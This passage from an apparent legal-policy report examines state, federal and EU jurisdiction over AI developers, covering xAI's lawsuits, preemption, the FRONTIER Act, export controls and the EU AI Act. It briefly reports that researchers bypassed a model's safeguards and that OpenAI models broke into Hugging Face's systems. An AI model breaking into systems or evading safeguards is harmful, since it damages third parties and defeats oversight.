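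The clinic example is a much stronger objection than the general attack on the statute. But it shows a defect in marginal cases, which a judge could fix by limiting the law to decisions with a real link to Colorado. It is no reason to prevent Colorado from protecting a job applicant in Denver.

xAI's *Pike* claim concentrated on cost. It said it would have to change Grok nationwide, and perhaps retrain it, to satisfy one state, while the legislature had made no findings that AI systems were causing discrimination. Federal and state laws already prohibited discrimination in the same areas. xAI also quoted the Colorado officials responsible for the law. Governor Jared Polis had warned about a patchwork of state rules when he signed it, and Weiser had called it "really problematic" in 2025.

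NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, similarly objected that Colorado was regulating developers with no presence in the state if their systems affected even one resident. Like xAI, its members have a commercial interest in the outcome, since they would have to pay for compliance or answer for violations. Their argument still merits consideration, but their cost estimates deserve the same scrutiny as the pork producers' did.

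A state can reply that these companies chose to sell there. *Ross* confirmed that a business serving several states normally has to follow the laws of each one. If serving one Colorado customer did not count as a connection, a developer could escape every other state's laws by keeping all its offices in California. The complaint cites four leading developers headquartered outside Colorado as evidence of overreach, but their location could equally show that a law limited to local companies would protect almost nobody.

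On 24 April, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It based its argument on equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that the government will not treat people differently because of characteristics such as race. The department objected that Colorado made companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. That objection would apply equally if xAI were based in Denver, so it does not strengthen the claim about Colorado's borders. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the intervention as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. The intervention came about four months after Executive Order 14365 directed the department to challenge such laws.

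Three days later a magistrate judge approved a pause that all sides had requested. Once the state adopts final rules under the law or any replacement, xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). Colorado cannot investigate or penalise violations until two weeks after the court rules on that request.

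Almost immediately, on 14 May, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the old law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the change may leave xAI with little or nothing to sue over. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the new rules for 26 October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

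Colorado dropped the broadest duties in its original law without a judge ruling on any of xAI's claims. The lawsuit's influence is hard to judge, because Colorado's leaders had been asking for changes since 2024 and had already delayed the law once. xAI could still challenge the new law on the same grounds.

### xAI's case against California

xAI's other important lawsuit, against California's attorney general Rob Bonta, does not depend on borders. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system that they offer to Californians. It covers free systems and releases going back to 2022. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, and on the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The company's headquarters are in Palo Alto,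 so it could hardly have complained that California was regulating an outsider.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. xAI's lawyers argue that even a partial list of sources could help rivals choose data for their own models. California replies that the law requires a high-level description and that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to reveal.

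Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that they seemed sceptical of xAI's case, although Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must still comply with the law. A win for California would only let it enforce the law while the rest of the case continues.

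Nine days before the hearing, the same appeals court had ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the state can require large companies doing business there to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The judges blocked requirements to report supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risks, finding that both probably violated the First Amendment. A summary of a company's training data looks more like a report on its own operations, but much of the data comes from other people, so xAI has some room to argue that the summary covers its supply chain.

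A broad ruling for xAI could damage state AI laws more than anything in the Colorado case. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear for transparency laws already in force and for future ones. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all require developers to publish information about their models. If the First Amendment prohibited that requirement, California could not impose it even on a company in San Francisco.

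xAI has also sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. That claim too rests on the First Amendment. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused to block the ban in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed.

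### Bringing the developer to court

Even if the law is valid, the state's courts need personal jurisdiction, which means power over the company. This is part of jurisdiction to adjudicate. Constitutional due process limits it, and some states' own statutes limit it further.

The modern test for whether a state can reach a company based elsewhere comes from *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945). Washington's unemployment office demanded contributions to the state fund from International Shoe, a Delaware company based in St Louis. The company had no office in Washington but employed 11 to 13 salesmen there. It argued that it was not present in the state. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Washington because the company had enough contact with the state to make a suit there fair, and the debt arose from that contact.

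A company can be sued on any kind of claim in a state where it is "at home", normally where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. For xAI, those states were Nevada and California when it sued Colorado. In other states, the claim has to arise from or relate to the company's dealings with that state.

Ford tried to narrow this rule after accidents in Montana and Minnesota involving an Explorer and a Crown Victoria. It had designed, built and first sold the cars elsewhere, so it argued that nothing it had done in either state had caused the accidents. All eight justices who took part rejected this argument in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). Ford had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states for years, which linked its business there closely enough to the lawsuits.

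Ford's loss makes it easier for a regulator to sue an out-of-state developer that has customers in the regulator's state. If New York sued a California developer over a missing safety report, the company could not avoid the suit by arguing that it trained the model in California, because it sells subscriptions to New Yorkers and the claim would concern the model they pay for.

Jurisdiction over websites is harder to settle because they are available everywhere at once. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his phone to buy exercise clothes from a California retailer. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, had put tracking software on the phone to build a profile of him. Shopify said it treated Californians like everyone else and had not targeted California in particular. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled against Shopify by ten votes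 to one. Under the ruling, a company that knowingly takes data from a device in California can be sued there, even if it does the same thing in every other state. An AI service that knows where its users are would be in much the same position, at least in the western states where the ruling applies.

A state's case for jurisdiction is weaker when another company stands between the developer and the victim. Suppose the Ohio firm in the invented example had used its sales agent to defraud someone in New Jersey instead of Kenya. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker injured his hand in a British metal-shearing machine that had reached the state through an Ohio distributor. The Court held that New Jersey could not hear his claim against the manufacturer because the manufacturer had not targeted the state. A developer with its own customers in New Jersey would be closer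 to Ford than to McIntyre. But a small developer that releases a model for anyone to download, and has no customers or marketing in New Jersey, could argue that it had not targeted the state either.

States might get around this by requiring consent. Pennsylvania treats an out-of-state company that registers to do business there as having agreed to face any claim in its courts. Robert Mallory, a Virginian who had worked for the Norfolk Southern railway in Ohio and Virginia, used this rule to sue the railway in Pennsylvania over exposure to toxic chemicals. The Supreme Court allowed the suit, five to four, in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023). Justice Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, suspected that the rule might violate the dormant commerce clause, but the Court did not decide that point. If a state made AI developers consent in the same way, its rule could therefore meet the requirements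 for personal jurisdiction and still be struck down under the dormant commerce clause.

### Documents and fines across state lines

An attorney general usually needs internal documents before deciding whether to sue. State laws allow the office to send a company a civil investigative demand, which orders it to hand over records before any lawsuit is filed. An office in another state can easily mail a demand to a company in San Francisco, but it is harder to make the company comply if it is reluctant.

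Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sent Twitter an investigative demand after it banned Donald Trump in January 2021. Twitter asked a federal court in California to stop the investigation, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for Texas, saying the request was premature. Twitter could ignore the demand without penalty until Paxton asked a judge to enforce it, and he had not done so.

Paxton was less successful with Media Matters, a campaign group in Washington, D.C., that had criticised X, formerly Twitter. In 2025 a federal appeals court there upheld an order blocking his demand because it appeared to be retaliation for the group's reporting. The judges also held that a court in Washington had jurisdiction over Paxton, who had sent someone there to deliver the demand. An attorney general who investigates a company in another state may therefore have to defend the investigation in court there.

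New Jersey's supreme court took a more generous view of such demands in *Silverman v. Berkson* (1995), holding that the state's securities regulator could subpoena someone outside New Jersey who had deliberately taken part in the state's market. The court accepted, however, that the regulator might need help from another state's courts to enforce the subpoena. Laws that require developers to report without being asked, as SB 53 does for serious safety incidents, avoid some of this difficulty but are less useful against a company that hides what happened.

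A state that wins in court has a large advantage over a foreign regulator. The Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the judgments of the others, so California must normally enforce a New York court's order to pay damages, even if its own courts would have decided the case differently. The Supreme Court has long recognised an exception for penal judgments, and a developer could argue that it covers a fine under the RAISE Act. New York could avoid that argument by collecting the fine within the state if the company had a bank account there or customers there owed it money.

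## Would federal law fill the gaps between the states?

Congress could stop New York from fining developers under the RAISE Act, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law in three ways.

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute which state laws it is displacing, as it did for airline prices, routes and services in 1978. Conflict preemption applies even without such wording, if a company cannot obey both the state and federal law or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A federal order overrode the Texas freight rates in the Shreveport case for this reason. Field preemption, the broadest kind, applies when Congress has taken over a subject so completely that states cannot add any rules, even ones that match the federal rules. Interstate wholesale electricity rates are such a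 subject, so Maryland could not adjust one.

All three kinds depend on an act of Congress. A federal agency can preempt state law through its regulations, but only within the powers a statute gives it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, so it cannot cancel a state law by itself. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) makes this point and was published four days after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Butler runs EPIC, a privacy group that opposes preemption, but the order's text supports him, because in it Trump directed officials to draft a bill for Congress.

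### Executive Order 14365 and what followed

Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. It objected to a patchwork of 50 regimes and to state laws that regulate beyond state borders. Because the order could not repeal those laws, it directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states on the list would lose some federal broadband funding. The order told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.

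The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. By May the other three jobs had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). The FCC would also have started from a weak position, because it had failed to bring broadband under telephone-style regulation, and AI models resemble telephone service even less. The Justice Department did back xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, but the state replaced its law before any judge ruled.

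On 20 March the White House published a four-page legislative framework, which did not preempt any state laws. The National Law Review describes it as favoring national uniformity and the use of existing agencies rather than a new AI regulator.

On 1 July, almost four months late, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, the FTC would use its power over deceptive practices against AI companies that distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed objectives (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). A state law that required such distortion would then conflict with federal law. The FTC (2026) gave as its example Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed seven weeks before the vote, and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory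 scheme".

A more serious weakness in the theory is that conflict preemption requires an actual conflict, and the FTC's complaint is about objectives that companies hide. A developer that told users it had adjusted its hiring tool to avoid discrimination could probably obey both Colorado and the FTC. A policy statement also only explains how an agency interprets its statute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the FTC cannot preempt laws that Congress has not displaced, and that judging the accuracy of AI outputs would violate the First Amendment (EFF (2026)). The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even a final version would have little effect on the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, since publishing a safety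 plan does not change a model's answers.

### The Great American AI Act

Congress could override state AI laws, which the president and the FTC could not, but its first attempt failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower version on 4 June 2026. Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. States could still have regulated how people use AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress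 With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements, would have overseen the system with $300 million over three years.

The draft might have had to pass through eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the rules on catastrophic risk became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

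### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California and New York, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives bigger companies more duties:

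| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also undergo an assessment by a licensed body at least every six months |

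The yearly auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, while the licensed body judges whether the framework is good enough. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the assessors. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each.

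State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue to collect the federal fines. They would normally have to notify federal officials first, and a state's case would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. The arrangement resembles the one for household movers.

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. But California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new", because the law had been in force for more than six months when Obernolte introduced the bill.

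Section 9(c) lists what states would keep:

- laws of general application that do not target AI developers
- rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, as long as they put no duties on developers over how they build, train, test or release models
- laws protecting children from harm by AI systems
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI

A New York hospital could therefore probably still sue a developer for negligence if the developer's model helped someone attack the hospital's computers. California's AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is fighting, would probably survive too, because the summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk. The broader preemption in the June draft would have covered that law, according to Trahan's office.

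### Floor preemption and the next Congress

On 19 November, a little over two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed changing section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would displace weaker state laws but keep more protective ones in force. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

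Some comparisons under a floor would be easy. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, so the bill's 72-hour deadline would replace it. But if a state allowed ten days and covered many more kinds of incident, a court would probably have to decide whether that law was more protective overall, after years of litigation. Developers would also gain less from a floor, since they would still have to follow the strictest state.

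If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before the current Congress ends, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority.

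That makes a floor the more likely version to pass the House. Passing the Senate would be harder, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes and Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Trump could also veto the bill. His 2025 order called for a national law that forbids conflicting state laws, which a floor would not do. Democrats are well short of the two-thirds they would need in each house to override him. A stricter form of preemption might please Trump but would be hard to get through a Democratic House.

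Democrats do not yet agree on who should handle AI either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships in November, which gives them 30.

### Would preemption recreate the Attleboro gap?

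After *Attleboro*, no regulator could set the price of wholesale power sold across a state line until Congress acted in 1935. If Congress displaced state AI laws without giving a federal regulator equal power, it could create the same gap for AI.

The moratorium that the Senate rejected fits this description well, because it would have limited state regulation of AI for ten years without creating a federal AI regulator to replace it. The FTC's theory partly fits, because the FTC can punish deception but has no general power to make developers test their models or publish safety plans.

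The FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator that is in some ways stronger than any state's. It could suspend a dangerous model for 90 days at a time, which no official can do under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In this respect, the bill is closer to the law that ended the Attleboro gap than to the ruling that caused it. But the version introduced in July would still leave two smaller gaps.

One problem is timing. The bill sets no delayed start date for section 9, so states would lose their powers as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish their safety frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. During those months, California could no longer demand incident reports, and the federal government might not be ready to receive them. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that delays section 9 until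 the federal duties begin.

The other gap concerns models below the federal threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, and thieves steal it. The company would have no federal duty to report the theft. A state could not require a report either, because section 9 covers incidents involving any AI model and defines a developer without mentioning computing power. States would have a better case for requiring safety plans and audits from developers of such models, since those parts of section 9 concern "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. California and New York already use the same threshold as the bill, so they would not lose a power they are using. But they could not lower their thresholds for incident reports if smaller models became more dangerous, and the Under Secretary could only raise the federal one.

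The case for excluding the states is weaker for AI disclosure than it was for electricity prices in *Attleboro*. Two states could not both set the price of the same electricity, but a developer can, at some expense, send separate incident reports to California and New York.

Unlike the 1935 law, the FRONTIER Act would also take away a power that states are using, because it would override a California law already in force. But it would let states enforce the federal rules and keep their general negligence and fraud laws, whereas Rhode Island was left with no power over the Attleboro rate.

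A federal regulator can also hardly use a power it has, as happened with FERC's joint boards. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would not need a licensed assessor until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, nobody could make those companies prove that their safety frameworks were adequate, because section 9 would stop the states from requiring it. Trahan's floor would solve most of this problem, since states could keep or pass stronger laws in the meantime.

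### Federal power beyond US borders

A federal law would not necessarily cover developers abroad. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", but in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. The Act would probably cover a foreign developer that sold its model to Americans, but probably not one that trained and sold its model entirely abroad.

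Export controls reach further, because the government applies them to a company at home and they still affect its products overseas. The Commerce Department can require a licence before controlled goods, software or technology leave the country. It can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). It can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without first issuing a public rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter.

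Anthropic received such a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, it had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. After the letter, the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. To be sure of complying, it shut off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company did this because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

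Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

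The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation on products that might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown examined both legal grounds in an article on Mondaq (2026).

The letter's coverage and its definition of an export were both open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including a Canadian in Toronto. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the model never leaves the company's servers. The department had concluded in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls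 to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government had a plausible legal framework. He thought export law best fit a model's weights, the numbers that let someone run their own copy. But a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users. He argued that to justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about that.

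Four members of Congress, including Obernolte, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice procedure that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications go through (S&P Global, 2026). His answer did not settle whether the law required public notice first.

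No court settled the question either. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter but dropped the case once the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos without a licence (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

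Anthropic said it had by then trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department therefore got commitments about future models without writing a rule or defending its legal theory in court. Kessler told the committee that other developers now knew about the "tools at our disposal".

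The FRONTIER Act would limit this power. Its emergency orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. But the June letter was based on the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models, so the department could argue that this was a different ground from catastrophic risk and send another letter.

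Export controls also do little to help people harmed abroad. In the invented case, the department might cut off Kenyan users of the California model, but that would not return the woman's savings or stop the Ohio company from calling other people in Kenya. Foreign governments have no say in when Washington uses the power. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI systems.

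## Which countries' AI laws apply to developers abroad?

The European Union (EU) designed its AI Act, passed in 2024, to cover American developers. South Korea and China also regulate foreign AI services, and the British government is trying to. Each requires some link between the developer and the country. In the EU that link is usually a customer, but European lawmakers worried that companies would find ways to serve Europeans without appearing to sell anything in the EU.

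### Article 2 of the EU AI Act

The first clause of Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. The provider is the company that develops the model or system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name.

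Placing a model or system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for payment or free of charge. A San Francisco company that lets people in France sign up for a free chatbot is therefore a provider under the Act, even if it has no office in Europe.

The same clause covers putting a system into service, which means supplying it directly to a customer for first use or using it oneself in the EU. A US bank that builds a tool for scoring loan applications and runs it only in its Dublin branch has put the tool into service, even though it has not sold it to anyone. This part of the clause applies to systems but not to models.

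A later clause covers providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) outside the EU if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". Recital 22, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, gives the reason. Without this clause, a European company could avoid the Act by sending data to a contractor abroad, which could run the data through a system never sold in Europe and send back the results.

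The recital is narrower than the clause, because it refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. If an Ohio consultancy writes an AI-generated report for a client in Chicago and the client forwards it to its Madrid office, the output is used in the EU, although the consultancy never intended that. The court in *Alcoa* faced a similar problem and required both intent and effect. European judges may well do the same, since otherwise a company's legal duties would depend on where its customers send its output. But a recital only helps to interpret the law and cannot override an article.

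*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the output clause as covering general-purpose models as well as systems, but the clause mentions only systems. The difference matters to a developer whose model reaches Europe through someone else's product.

### Sold in France, or used from Ohio

Suppose a developer in California trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. That is below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, so neither state would treat the company as a frontier developer. But the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*).

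If the developer sells subscriptions in France, it has placed the model on the market. It must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Because of the systemic risk, it must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Now suppose the developer sells only to Americans. One customer, an Ohio company, builds a recruitment tool on the model. A German manufacturer emails its job applications to the company, which runs them through the tool and emails back a ranked list. The output clause covers the Ohio company, and the Act classes ranking job applicants as high-risk. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Recruitment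 tools fall under the earlier date, so for another year the Ohio company will be within the Act's scope but have few duties under it.

The California developer is probably outside the Act in this version, because the Ohio company's tool never leaves Ohio. If the Ohio company sold the tool in Germany, the developer would also count as having placed its model on the market under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, unless it had clearly ruled out use in the EU. If a fault in the model led the tool to rank a German applicant unfairly, the applicant would have a case against the Ohio company, but the Act would give European regulators little power over the developer, which is the company that could fix the fault.

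### Models that never leave the company

A developer might also keep its best model for its own engineers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that an unreleased research model had played the broadest confirmed role. The incident prompted Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, to ask whether the AI Act covers internal models. Andrš argued that companies cannot assume such models are exempt.

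The argument is strongest for systems that employees use in Europe. Under the Act, a developer puts a system into service when it uses the system itself in the EU, so the Act would cover a coding agent in the developer's Dublin office even if no customer ever used it. Ansari cites earlier research that found the Act applies to internal systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would work in practice.

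Such coverage would achieve little, though. Writing code is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so few duties would apply to the agent. The rules on testing for catastrophic risks apply to providers of general-purpose models, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before release.

Supporters of wider coverage can point to Recital 97. It exempts a developer's own model from the model rules if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that the rules cover some internal models, which might include an unreleased model that checks every answer a developer's chatbot gives to Europeans. They can also cite the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross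 the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends.

These points make a good case for covering the model that checks the chatbot. The case is weaker for a model that only writes research code in California, because European courts do not let a recital create a duty that the articles lack. Such a model could still hack a company in Europe, and the AI Act might give the EU no power over the model until its developer released it.

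### Ways to stay outside

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In one example it gives, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar seeds that did not legally count as genetically modified. AI companies have a financial reason to look for similar workarounds. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 per cent to development costs.

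The simplest way to stay outside the Act is to block European users and forbid customers to use the output in the EU. A company that does this sincerely gives up the European market, which the Act allows. But the output clause covers a company that blocks European users while a foreign affiliate runs the system and sends the results to Europe, as Recital 22 describes. This is hard to detect, because the German manufacturer may not know whether software or a person ranked its applicants, and a regulator would know even less.

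Yew and colleagues also suggest that a firm could have a person make the decision after seeing the system's output. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so the firm could argue that a tool which only gives advice is not an AI system. This argument looks weak, because the definition lists recommendations among an AI system's outputs and allows for varying levels of autonomy. Involving a person might help the firm more under the output clause. If a recruiter in Ohio read the tool's ranking and then wrote a shortlist, the company could say that the manufacturer had received the recruiter's opinion, not the system's output. Yew and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that firms were doing any of this, but most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect.

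### Representatives, the AI Office and fines

A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative is a person or firm inside the EU that answers to the regulator on the developer's behalf. Developers of free, open-source models do not need one unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The representative checks that the developer has prepared its documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and supplies it to the regulator on request. If the representative believes that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the regulator why. The fines for breaking the model rules still fall on the developer, so appointing a representative does not give the EU any assets to seize.

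The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, regulates general-purpose models. The model rules have applied to developers since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can now demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. It can then require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. Its strongest power is to restrict a model's availability in the EU or remove it from the market. It cannot order a company in California to stop training a model, though the FRONTIER Act would allow the US Secretary of Commerce to do so.

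Many developers rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. A developer can refuse to sign the code and still sell in Europe, as Meta did in 2025. The *Global AI Governance Overview* therefore goes too far when it treats the code as a condition of access to the European market. It gives the example that OpenAI could not sell in the EU if it had trained a model on a pirate website in Ukraine. The Act does, however, require every provider to have a copyright policy, and another recital extends this duty to training outside the EU.

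The maximum fine for breaking the model rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7 per cent applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. Because both percentages are of worldwide turnover, a developer that earns almost all its money in America could owe far more than it makes in Europe, although the Commission might struggle to collect the fine if the developer had no assets there.

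### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

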